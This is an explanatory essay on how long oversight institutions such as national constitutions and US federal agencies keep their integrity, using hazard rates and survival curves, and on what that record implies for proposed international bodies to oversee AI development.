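# How long oversight institutions keep their integrity: the historical record and what it implies for AI oversight

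## What it means to measure how long an institution keeps its integrity

An oversight institution is a body or set of rules whose job is to check a more powerful actor, such as a government, an agency or a company. Examples include constitutions, audit offices, financial regulators and intelligence committees. An institution keeps its integrity as long as it has the powers, people and independence to do the job its founders gave it. Many institutions survive after losing one of these, so founding and closing dates alone don't show how long oversight lasts.

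The question matters for AI governance because some proposals depend on new bodies that would have to work for a generation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. A technical body would monitor the larger training runs that the treaty still allowed and, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), could pause a run that alarmed it. Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and meanwhile build an international oversight system that "does not collapse over time". Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might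 fail, and the threats they name include countries outside it and covert projects by states inside it. The agreement could also fail if the technical body itself decayed, and outsiders might be slow to notice the decay.

### Four ways to fail

Termination is the formal end of an institution by abolition, replacement or merger, and it usually has a recorded date. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for advice on science and technology, and closed it in 1995. The federal government's manual lists the agencies that have ended since 1933. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, some of which had closed by 1997.

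Legal weakening happens when a legislature or court reduces an institution's powers or protections without abolishing it. An institution can also lose effective power while the law stays the same. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, but they also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If their separate restrictions on research did not stop that trend, in five years a run just under the limit would produce the same capability as a run 243 times larger today. Inspectors would still have all their original powers, but the limit would allow runs as capable as those it was meant to ban.

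A dormant body exists in law but cannot act, for example because it has too few members for a quorum.

An oversight body is captured when it serves those it oversees (industry capture) or the politicians in power (political capture) instead of its mandate. The temptation to capture a body grows with the value of its decisions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a new organization specify the conditions under which states may relax limits on AI development. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet such conditions, whether or not doing so serves their purpose, and warns that other actors may try to keep the limits in place after the danger has passed. Companies that game the conditions could easily go on to pressure the people who write them.

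When an institution is terminated, a statute records the date. Legal weakening often leaves the same kind of record, and vacancies or missed meetings show roughly when a body went dormant. Capture leaves no such record, so observers have to infer it from the body's decisions. To do that, they must judge what an independent body would have decided on the same facts, and reasonable observers disagree about that. Researchers who want large samples therefore tend to count terminations. This measures survival, which overstates integrity because a dormant or captured body still counts as surviving.

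Counting the institutions that survive can greatly overstate how many still work. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted international economic organizations from 1950 onward by whether they met at least once a year and made some progress on their mandates. About 52% did. Nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, with open offices and some activity but little progress, and around 10% were dead. A count of survivors would therefore include about 90% of the organizations, though barely half were working. The gap may be even wider, since many of the dead organizations still exist in name. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic bloc, went dormant four months after its founding in 1988 and at one point went eighteen years without a full meeting, yet an earlier dataset codes it as alive in 2004. Gray's organizations promote trade rather than oversee others, so the percentages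 may not apply to watchdogs, but counting survivors probably overstates how many watchdogs work too.

A dormant institution can sometimes recover. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for United Nations University, Gray (2026) compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past level. Gray argues that a stagnant organization that keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory until politics allow it to adapt. Outsiders can observe meetings and activities, but these indicators would miss capture, because a captured regulator can still meet every month and publish on schedule.

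Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve articles and found that researchers disagree over whether a merger, a reorganization or even a new name ends an organization. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic agency in 1998, the agency carried on, but under some definitions one organization had ended and another had begun. One team counted 109 terminations among 153 organizations in 23 years, a share so high that Kuipers and colleagues suspect a bias in the definition. Lewis counts a termination only when an agency is eliminated with all its functions, or when its name, location and function all change together. Even then, the work often continues elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board.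 A termination rate can therefore understate how well oversight survives as well as overstate it, and rates from studies that define termination differently are not directly comparable.

### Hazard, survival and half-life

The hazard rate is the probability that an institution fails in a given year, given that it has not failed before. The survival curve is the share of institutions that have not failed, plotted against age. The half-life is the age by which half of them have failed. These measures can be used for any of the four failures, provided that whoever compiles the data uses one definition throughout.

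In an invented example, ten agencies are founded in different years. By the time the data end, five have closed, at ages 3, 6, 10, 15 and 22. The other five are still open, at ages 8, 12, 18, 25 and 30. Their final lifespans are unknown, except that each will be longer than the agency's present age. Agencies still open when the data end are called right-censored, and they are common in real records. In Lewis's data, which stop at the end of 1997, 38% of the agencies are right-censored.

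The standard method counts each agency for exactly as long as anyone observed it. At each closure, it takes the agencies still under observation, calculates the share that survived, and multiplies these shares together. Two simpler methods give a median lifetime that is too short. Dropping the agencies that are still open gives a median of 10 years, because it counts only the five that closed. Treating the open agencies as if they had all closed on the last day of the data gives 13.5 years, which is still too short.

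| Age at closure | Agencies under observation just before | Share that came through | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 10 | 7 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 15 | 5 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 22 | 3 | 2/3 | 37% |

The number under observation drops from 9 to 7 between the closures at ages 6 and 10 because one agency closed at 6 and another is only 8 years old. The curve first falls below 50% at age 22, so the half-life is 22 years, more than twice the estimate from the closed agencies alone. The ten agencies have a combined record of 149 agency-years with five closures, so the average hazard is 3.4% a year. Both figures are rough because there are so few agencies.

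Other sampling mistakes make institutions look more durable than they are. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of whether government organizations are immortal looked at agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. Lewis points out that the sample excludes agencies created and abolished between those years. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would not be counted, so the sample overstates how long agencies generally last.

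### Converting a rate into a lifetime

If the hazard h is the same at every age, the share of institutions that survive to age t is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

and setting S(t) to one half gives

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h.

National constitutions, for instance, have a half-life of about 19 years. If the hazard h is constant, it is 0.693/19, or about 3.6% a year, and 16% of constitutions survive 50 years. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, h has to be −ln(0.9)/50, or about 0.2% a year. That is roughly one-seventeenth of the rate for constitutions and corresponds to a half-life of about 330 years.

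| Hazard per year | Half-life | Surviving 10 years | Surviving 20 years | Surviving 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 years | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2% | 35 years | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 3.6% | 19 years | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% | 37% | 8% |

(Strictly, h is a continuous rate and the yearly probability of failure is 1 − exp(−h), but at these sizes the two nearly coincide.)

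### When the hazard changes with age

A constant hazard is a convenient assumption, but there are reasons to doubt it. A view in political science that goes back to Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) is that bureaus become less likely to die as they age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model that predicts the risk should instead start low and peak later. Abolishing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians do it only after they have learned how the agency performs.

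With a changing hazard, the formula becomes S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the sum of the yearly hazards up to age t, and the half-life no longer determines the rest of the curve. Suppose one group of institutions faces a hazard of 6% a year for its first ten years and 1% a year after that. Its half-life is 19 years, and 37% of the group reaches age 50. A second group that faces 1% a year for ten years and 6.6% a year after that also has a half-life of 19 years, but only 6% of it reaches age 50. The constant-hazard formula would have given 16% for both. Anyone who extrapolates from a half-life to a much longer span is therefore assuming something about how the hazard changes with age, even if they haven't examined it.

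The average hazard can also fall over time without any institution becoming safer. Suppose half of a population of institutions faces a constant hazard of 10% a year and the other half 1%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After twenty years, most of the fragile half has failed, and the average among the survivors is about 2.3%. Old institutions may therefore have low failure rates because age protects them or because the weak ones have already failed, and the survival curve alone cannot show which. This matters to the designer of a new body, because only the first explanation implies that the body will grow safer if it survives its early years.

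### How much a clean record proves

Some groups of institutions have no recorded failures, but their hazard may still be above zero. If the yearly hazard is h, the chance of seeing no failure in N institution-years is exp(−hN), which falls to 5% when hN reaches about 3. So N failure-free institution-years give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the yearly hazard.

The upper bound on the hazard falls slowly as clean years accumulate. One body with fifty clean years is consistent with a hazard of up to 6% a year, which would mean a half-life of under 12 years. Five new bodies with three clean years each are consistent with a hazard of up to 20% a year. Lowering the bound to 0.2%, the rate required for a 90% chance of keeping integrity for 50 years, takes 1,500 clean institution-years, such as thirty bodies with fifty clean years each.

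Even those 1,500 years count in full only if the failures are independent. One coup, court ruling or election can make several institutions fail at once, so thirty bodies under the same government may carry little more information than one. The bound also assumes that nobody picked the bodies because they had lasted. And it covers only the kind of failure that someone checked for, so fifty years without abolition limit the hazard of abolition but not of capture.

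### Choosing a reference class

A hazard rate describes a group, so a forecaster who applies it to a single institution has to decide which group, or reference class, the institution belongs to. The technical body in the MIRI treaty would be an international organization, an inspectorate and a regulator of a fast-moving industry, and it would depend on the cooperation of two rival powers. Each description suggests different precedents, with different records. About 10% of Gray's economic organizations were dead, whereas 62% of Lewis's US agencies had ended by 1997. Some of that difference comes from the definitions, but a forecaster who uncritically accepted one figure would reach a very different view of the treaty from one who accepted the other.

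No statistical rule determines the right reference class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of personal belief, so calling an estimate a judgment does not remove it. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but has fewer members. By the 3/N rule, five close precedents with ten clean years each cannot rule out a hazard of 6% a year. A broad class supplies thousands of institution-years, but most come from institutions that never faced an opponent as strong as the one in question. A sensible forecaster makes estimates from several classes and treats the spread between them as part of the uncertainty.

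## National constitutions: half are gone within about 19 years

National constitutions are the largest and oldest group of rules meant to bind a more powerful actor, and their dates are mostly on public record. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the first comprehensive study of how long they last, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that only half last more than 19 years. (The publisher's online description says nine years, evidently a misprint.) In the book's conclusion, they note that this matches Thomas Jefferson's proposal that every constitution expire after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from European life expectancies that most of the adults who adopted a constitution would be dead by then.

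### How the study dates a birth and a death

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier working paper by the same authors, explains the method most clearly, though its figures differ slightly from the book's. It counts a document as a constitution if the document meets any one of three conditions: it has a name such as "Constitution" or "Basic Law", it contains provisions that make it the country's highest law, or it establishes or suspends an executive or a legislature. About 90% of the documents qualify by name alone. The paper excludes the United Kingdom, which has no single constitutional text.

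A constitution's life runs from the year a government promulgates or reinstates it to the year another constitution replaces it or the government formally suspends it. To classify heavy revisions, Elkins and colleagues call a change an amendment if the people making it follow the existing amendment procedure, and a replacement if they don't. The US Constitution therefore counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, because the drafters in Philadelphia ignored the procedure in the Articles. The rule produces some odd results, since South Korea has overhauled its constitution several times by formal amendment, whereas Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result new. As a check, Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features. New constitutions correlated with their predecessors at 0.53, and amended ones with their earlier versions at 0.98, so replacements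 usually did change much more.

Their census for 1789 to 2006 contains 792 constitutional systems. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82. The remaining 192 (24%) were still in force, so their final lifespans are unknown and the data are right-censored. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* draws on a larger set, which includes 935 constitutions up to 2005 according to a review by Jakab (2011).

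All of these are formal endings, so the 19-year half-life measures only how long constitutions last before formal termination. In an early draft from 2006, the authors considered dating a constitution's death from when it stopped having practical effect, but they had no way to measure that for every country since 1789.

### The survival curve

In the 2007 draft, about 7% of constitutions end before age two and half are gone by age 18. The share left at age 50 is 19% in one passage and 25% in another. If surviving constitutions ended at a constant rate, with half gone by age 18, 15% would be left at age 50. The rate therefore seems to fall somewhat with age. It averages 3.9% a year up to age 18 and then between 2.2% and 3.0% a year up to age 50, depending on which figure is right. The fall may only reflect the early loss of fragile constitutions, rather than constitutions becoming more durable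 as they age.

The two versions of the study disagree about when the risk is highest. The draft has peaks near ages 10 and 35, with the risk staying fairly high until almost 50. The finished book has a single peak at age 15, according to an extract that Elkins posted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). At that age about 27 in 1,000 constitutions end each year, and the rate falls to about 20 in 1,000 by age 50. The second peak in the draft may have been a quirk of the data or the smoothing. The book's rates are also hard to reconcile with its 19-year half-life, because if the risk never rose above 2.7% a year, the half-life would be at least 26 years. The 19-year figure is probably the better guide to how many constitutions end, and the risk curve is useful mainly for its shape. In both versions old constitutions still fail, as in 1974, when Sweden replaced one that had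 lasted 165 years.

Lifespans differ widely between regions and periods, as the averages in the 2007 draft show:

| Group of constitutions | Mean lifespan |
|---|---|
| World, since 1789 | 17 years |
| Africa | 10.2 years |
| Latin America | 12.4 years |
| Asia | 19 years |
| Western Europe | 32 years |
| World, through the First World War | 21 years |
| World, since the First World War | 12 years |

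These means are better for comparing groups than for predicting how long a constitution will last. A few very long-lived constitutions would normally pull the mean above the median, but the world mean is slightly below it, so it probably understates how long constitutions last. The Dominican Republic, with 29 constitutions since 1844, and Haiti, with 24, together account for 7% of the world total. *Book Review* (2009), a blog post on the finished book, suggests that the world average would be at least a bit longer without them.

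The decline in lifespan over time is more worrying for anyone designing an institution now. After accounting for wars, coups, wealth and other risk factors, Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions adopted after 1945 had about 1.7 times the yearly risk of ending of those adopted before 1919. Constitutions last longer in democracies. In Leviton's interview *Made to Be Broken*, the legal scholar Richard Albert cites an average of 43 years, which he attributes to Elkins and colleagues. Part of that gap may be reverse causation, since a coup that ends a constitution often ends the democracy as well.

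*Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!*, from the Comparative Constitutions Project, announces the latest version of Elkins and Ginsburg's chronology, which runs through 2025. For 2024 and 2025, the announcement lists new constitutions in Gabon, Togo and Guinea and a suspension in Syria. If that list is complete, four constitutions ended in about 380 country-years, or roughly 1% a year. This is well below the long-run rate, but new constitutions tend to come in waves after great conflicts, so two years with few endings can't show that the risk has fallen for good. The announcement gives no new estimate of the half-life.

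### Why a leader replaces a constitution

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as staying in office for another term. In their model, a war, an economic crisis or some other shock may first raise the value of acting outside the limits, although leaders can be tempted without one. The leader then decides whether to obey. A leader who decides not to obey can either change the limit legally, through an amendment or a favorable court ruling, or replace or suspend the whole constitution. Rival politicians, ordinary citizens and others who could resist then either punish the leader or acquiesce. The leader anticipates their reaction when making the earlier choices.

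Resistance is hard to organize. Citizens do best if they all confront the leader together, and somewhat worse if they all give in. The worst outcome for any one of them is to resist alone and fail, so someone who doesn't know what the others will do has good reason to stay at home. A written constitution can help because everyone can look up what counts as a violation and expect others to recognize it too. This argument works if people are willing to resist as long as enough others join them. The situation is therefore only loosely like the prisoner's dilemma to which the authors compare it. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each citizen would be better off staying at home even if everybody else resisted, and a shared definition of a violation would not change that.

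The model also implies that making a constitution easy to amend can help it survive while weakening its limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader values another term at 10. Replacing the constitution takes 4 in effort and risks a punishment that would subtract 20. Amending away the term limit carries no such risk and takes 3 in effort under easy rules or 12 under hard ones. With weak enforcement (a 20% chance of punishment), replacement is worth 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 to the leader. With strong enforcement (a 50% chance), it is worth 10 − 4 − 10 = −4.

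| | Hard to amend | Easy to amend |
|---|---|---|
| Weak enforcement | Leader replaces the constitution; the limit goes | Leader amends; the constitution survives and the limit goes |
| Strong enforcement | Leader obeys; the constitution and the limit survive | Leader amends; the constitution survives and the limit goes |

In this example, easy amendment saves the document when enforcement is weak, but it never saves the term limit. When enforcement is strong, easy amendment removes a limit that would otherwise have held. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that easy amendment may encourage a leader to break limits, but the outcome they measure is whether the document survives.

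Latin American presidents have escaped term limits both by replacing constitutions and by amending them. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being reelected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and issued another. When legislatures would not pass the amendments they wanted, Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela oversaw new constitutions, in 1993 and 1999, that extended the presidential term. Presidents in Argentina, Colombia and, under a later constitution, Brazil got amendments that let them run again, and those constitutions survived. Mexico's 1917 constitution kept its one-term limit, which the authors credit to the document's enormous legitimacy. A survival table would count all four of these constitutions as survivors, although only Mexico's kept the limit.

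### Amendment, review, ratification and length

To test the model, Elkins and colleagues used 12,454 country-years from 185 countries to estimate how much each factor multiplies the yearly hazard of a constitution ending. A coup multiplied it by about 2.2 and defeat in war by about 1.5, though more than half of constitutions still survived major shocks of this kind. One design feature, a court with the power to review laws against the constitution, cut the hazard by 43%. They attribute this to judges' ability to reinterpret an old text to suit new conditions, which gives leaders less reason to discard it.

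Ease of amendment had an even larger effect. To measure it, the authors estimated how each procedural rule, such as the required majority or the number of bodies that must agree, affected the yearly chance of an amendment, then calculated that chance for each constitution as if everything else about the country were average. They did not count amendments because the conditions that lead a country to amend its constitution often also lead it to replace it. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, against 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. At a constant hazard, these figures correspond to 0.7% and 4.1% a year, or half-lives of about 97 and 17 years. Even the rate for easily amended constitutions is well above the 0.2% a year that would give a 90% chance of lasting 50 years.

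The 70% and 13% come from the draft, and the final estimate of the effect may be smaller. The chapter *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* describes the effect of design as almost as dramatic as that of motorcycle helmets, which cut rider deaths by 39%. The draft's figures imply a cut of about 80%. If the hazard is constant, cutting it by 39% would raise the half-life from 19 years to 31 and the share of constitutions that reach age 50 from 16% to 33%. That gain is worthwhile, but most constitutions would still end within 50 years.

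Public ratification helped constitutions last in democracies. In the most autocratic countries, constitutions ratified by referendum or by an elected convention had about a 41% higher risk of ending than others, but the difference shrank and then reversed as countries became more democratic. This would make sense if ratification works by giving people a stake in the document, since a dictator's referendum gives them little. Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, summarizes the book's broader argument that groups that help to draft or approve a constitution become attached to it and are more willing to defend it. Friedman also says that constitutions written under foreign occupation have been less stable. The evidence for this is weaker than the summary suggests, because the 2007 draft found no clear effect of occupation after allowing for other factors.

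In the draft, the authors had predicted that long, detailed constitutions would be harder to adapt and would die sooner, but these lasted slightly longer. In the book, they expected specificity to prolong a constitution's life, along with flexibility and inclusion. Friedman lists their reasons: detailed drafting settles disputes in advance, the effort invested makes the parties reluctant to start again, and a detailed text gives people a reason to keep it current. Jakab adds that detail helps only when the text is flexible, because groups that have written their particular wishes into a constitution will then defend it. These explanations are plausible, but the authors first predicted the opposite, so the same data can't count as an independent test of them. An earlier study of US state constitutions, which the draft cites, had found that shorter ones were more durable.

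New Hampshire shows how hard it is to test the effects of such features with single cases. Its 1776 constitution was short, had no amendment procedure and was never submitted to the people for approval. It lasted eight years. The 1784 constitution was more detailed, won approval in town meetings after years of drafting, and required a new convention every seven years. It is still in force. Friedman finds that the contrast fits the theory, but calls the essay a thought experiment. The drafters of 1776 also intended their constitution to last only until the conflict with Britain ended.

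### Are the amendment rules the cause?

Nobody assigned amendment rules to countries at random. A country whose main parties trust one another may find it easy to agree on a flexible procedure, and would probably have kept its constitution for a long time under a rigid one too. The study controls for wealth, ethnic diversity, level of democracy and the age of the state, but trust between parties is hard to measure. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the same statistical model to longer-term causes and found that natural endowments, diversity within the population and historical legacies affect the risk of failure beyond the effects of design and current conditions. The design effects remain, but the original model left out causes that may be related to the rules a country chooses.

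The measure of amendment ease is itself an estimate, and Elkins and colleagues did not adjust their margins of error for the uncertainty in it. Two of the three authors, Ginsburg and Melton, later cast doubt on whether amendment rules matter much. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), they found that a country's "amendment culture", measured by its record of past amendments, predicts constitutional change better than the choice of rule does. Tsebelis (2025) reports in the *Introduction* to a book on constitutional amendments that, across 790 constitutions, the variables for the rules were never statistically significant and often had the wrong sign.

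If how often a country amends its constitution depends on culture rather than rules, a founder can write a simple amendment procedure and still get a constitution that nobody amends. The 70% survival rate would then describe countries that adapt their constitutions readily, and copying their rules would not reproduce it. Tsebelis disagrees, arguing from the constitutions of all democratic countries that rigid rules do lead to fewer amendments when researchers measure rigidity properly. This dispute over amendment frequency concerns only the first step in the argument that flexible rules prolong a constitution's life. Until it is settled, the draft's estimate is better read as an upper range for what amendment rules can do than as a forecast for a new institution.

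### When the document outlasts its limits

Norway's constitution of 1814 is the favorite example of a constitution that lasted because it was flexible. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton argue that it is a better model than the older US Constitution, which has survived with few of the features their theory recommends. Elkins and colleagues, in their book, compare the US document to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking and eating a lot of chocolate. The Local reported that Norway had made 316 amendments, in 67 different years, by the bicentennial in 2014, and that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions had ever reached the age of 100. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the program that published Ginsburg and Melton's study. Norway was also chosen because its constitution lasted, so the case can't show how many flexible constitutions failed.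 The 200 years include the German occupation of 1940 to 1945, when the constitution did not govern the country in practice.

Amending Norway's constitution takes longer than the word "flexible" suggests. Members of parliament must propose an amendment soon after one general election and can vote on it only after the next, when it needs a two-thirds majority to pass. A party that wins a landslide therefore has to face the voters again before it can change the constitution.

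Hungary also required a two-thirds vote in a single-chamber parliament to change its constitution, but it did not require an intervening election. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won that majority in 2010. Within two years they had narrowed the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, and adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect in 2012. A 2013 amendment annulled the court's rulings from before the new constitution. The government had the votes for each step and never had to suspend the constitution. Writing in 2011, Jakab thought it was hard to predict how long the Fundamental Law would last. The chronology can record one replacement and then a surviving document, but many of the changes that weakened the court came before or after the replacement.

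A constitution can also gain force long after its adoption. According to Elkins and colleagues, Mexico's 1917 constitution did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, and brought real political competition only after amendments in the 1990s. Measuring its integrity from 1917 would therefore count decades when much of the document did not work as written. France has replaced its constitution from time to time and remained a democracy, so the limits in a constitution can outlast the document.

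ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building* found that anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of constitutional amendments adopted in 2025, to concentrate power in the executive, undermine the rule of law or encroach on human rights. Only a few countries added democratic safeguards.

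## US federal agencies: how often they are abolished and why

Estimates of how long US federal agencies last differ about twelvefold. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study found that around 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 were gone 50 years later, a rate of 0.3% a year and a half-life of more than 200 years. Lewis counted 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years among agencies created since 1946. That is 3.9% a year, or a half-life of about 18 years if the rate is constant, close to that of national constitutions. A new agency would have an 85% chance of reaching age 50 at Kaufman's rate, compared with 14% at Lewis's.

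Lewis's 2002 article reports that 62% of agencies were terminated, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) gives 59%, from a revised list of 423 agencies. It also reports a median lifetime of ten years, which is too short to use as a half-life. Both this median and the reported mean of 14.5 years seem to treat agencies still open at the end of 1997 as if they had closed then, since the mean is roughly the total number of agency-years divided by the number of agencies.

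### Why the rates differ so much

Kaufman's 27 terminated agencies must all come from the 1923 group, which had about 180 members if 15% of them ended. Dividing 27 by all 421 of his agencies gives only 6%, which understates the rate because the 421 include agencies that first appeared in the 1973 list and could not have ended by then.

Following the 1923 group would give the right rate if every agency faced the same constant risk of abolition. If some agencies are more fragile than others, it gives too low a rate for new agencies, because few fragile ones last long enough to be on the list. Suppose a government has always created equal numbers of fragile agencies, with a 10% risk of abolition each year, and durable ones, with a 1% risk. About 91% of the agencies open in any given year will be durable. A researcher who lists all the agencies open in one year and checks again 50 years later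 will find 45% gone and infer a rate of 1.2% a year. A researcher who follows every agency created over 52 years, as Lewis did, will find a rate of 3.4% a year.

Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) write that these agencies largely performed core state functions, which governments seldom alter, and that Kaufman acknowledged that the selection favored continuity.

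The two studies also define death differently. According to Kuipers and colleagues, Kaufman considered an organization alive as long as it kept its boundaries without interruption. Lewis also counts some reorganizations as deaths. For example, the federal government eliminated four narcotics agencies when it set up the Drug Enforcement Administration. Lewis's method counts this as four deaths, even though supporters of strict enforcement got a stronger agency. Neither researcher applied the other's definition to the same list, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from definitions and how much from sampling.

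Later studies of other groups of agencies give rates between these two. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent agencies, which sit outside the cabinet departments. A 2010 study by Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed the 63 agencies created under the New Deal in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Each rate below is the study's terminations divided by its agency-years, except Kaufman's, which is calculated from the 15% loss over 50 years.

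| Group of agencies | Terminations | Rate per year | Half-life if the rate is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In executive departments in 1923, followed to 1973 (Kaufman) | 27 | 0.3% | 213 years |
| Independent agencies, 1933–2011 (Boin and colleagues) | 74 | 1.5% | 46 years |
| New Deal agencies, followed to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | 47 | 2.5% | 27 years |
| Created 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 251 | 3.9% | 18 years |

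The last column can mislead because it assumes a constant rate of loss. Of the 63 New Deal agencies, 54% lasted no more than 12 years, but 20 lasted at least 50. Their half-life was therefore closer to 12 years than 27, with heavy losses early and few later. Lewis's agencies probably followed a similar pattern. The 2004 article gives most types about a 20% to 25% chance of reaching age 50, more than the 14% that a constant rate implies, so more of the losses must have come early. A founder who relied on the average rate would underestimate the risk in the first decade.

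### Elections, wars and deficits

Lewis attributes many terminations to changes of party control. Opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation try to destroy it once they win power. Under President Eisenhower, for example, the agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Its staff had angered members of Congress with their forecasts of cotton prices, and had angered southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race.

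Lewis estimated how much each condition changed an agency's risk of being abolished in a given year, holding the others constant. The risk was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as it was under divided government. In wartime it was about two and a half times as high as in peacetime, because Congress lets wartime presidents reorganize more freely. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action, which a president can often undo alone.

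A hazard of 3% a year under a friendly president would thus become 5% under an opposing one. The agency's chance of surviving two presidential terms would then be 67% instead of 79%.

The risk of abolition is greatest when unified control passes from the party that created an agency to the other party. Lewis reports a 236% increase in the hazard, but that figure appears to come from adding separate percentage effects, which multiply in this type of model. The published coefficients imply a hazard about 4.9 times that of an agency under divided government with no change of party since its creation, and about 2.8 times that of an agency under the unified government that created it.

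Governments also abolish agencies that their own party created. Democrats created the New Deal agencies, and a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83% of those that ended. The Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, closed none. Some of the early closures may have happened only because the agencies had finished their work. Agencies set up for Depression relief lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

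In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were more likely to be terminated when federal deficits were smaller, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. They estimated that an improvement of about $100 billion in the federal budget balance (in 1995 dollars) raised the hazard of termination by roughly 50%. They argue that closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, a replacement body and deals with the agency's supporters. Another possibility is that governments with money to spend create large new agencies that absorb older ones. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models.

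### A model of politicians who learn

Carpenter and Lewis also asked at what age an agency is most at risk. In their model, a politician who creates an agency does not know how often it will bungle its work or act against the politician's wishes. Both kinds of trouble come to light only occasionally, through a scandal or a complaint. The model assumes that they arrive at random, at a rate fixed for each agency, and that the politician knows only the average rate for all agencies. The politician keeps a running score for each one:

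S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Here Z(t) is the total cost of the trouble an agency has caused by age t, and λt is what an average agency would have cost by then. The politician's best policy is to abolish the agency the first time S(t) rises above a fixed barrier. The barrier is higher than the cost of abolition because abolition is practically irreversible and waiting gives the politician more information.

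Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average agency has one scandal every five years, each scandal counts as 1, and the barrier is 2. An agency with scandals at ages 2, 3 and 4 has a score of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 after the third, so the politician abolishes it. If the scandals come at ages 4, 9 and 14 instead, the score after the third is only 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, and the agency survives.

The hazard therefore starts at zero, since trouble takes time to accumulate. It rises as the worst agencies reach the barrier and falls once most of them have gone. Some agencies never reach the barrier. This pattern differs from Downs's view that the hazard falls from the start, and from theories in which the founding coalition protects an agency at first and the hazard rises as that coalition breaks up.

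Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out temporary ones. Their main result is that the risk of abolition peaks five years after creation, but the exact age is uncertain. Estimating the risk separately for each year does not distinguish a peak in year 2 from one in year 5. Smoother curves put the peak between 5 and 12 years, and the article's conclusion gives 12 years as the best estimate. In the year-by-year model, the rise from the first year to the fifth is significant only at about the 10% level. The evidence against a steady fall from creation is stronger, because the smoother models also reject it.

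In the model, the politician sees only trouble that becomes public, and counts defiance as trouble. An oversight agency that has quietly stopped doing its work therefore builds up a better score than a watchdog that embarrasses politicians. In the example above, 20 quiet years bring the score down to −4, and it would then take seven scandals in quick succession to cross the barrier.

### How much insulation helps

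Congress can try to protect an agency by limiting the president's influence over it. Lewis tested several such limits using data on the same postwar agencies. One exempts an agency from review by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that otherwise decides what the agency may request from Congress.

| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving 50 years |
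|---|---|---|
| Exemption from OMB budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% without it |
| Limit on appointees from one party | 5% | More than twice as high as without it |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 14% | About 35%, against 25% without them |
| Creation by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than by executive action |

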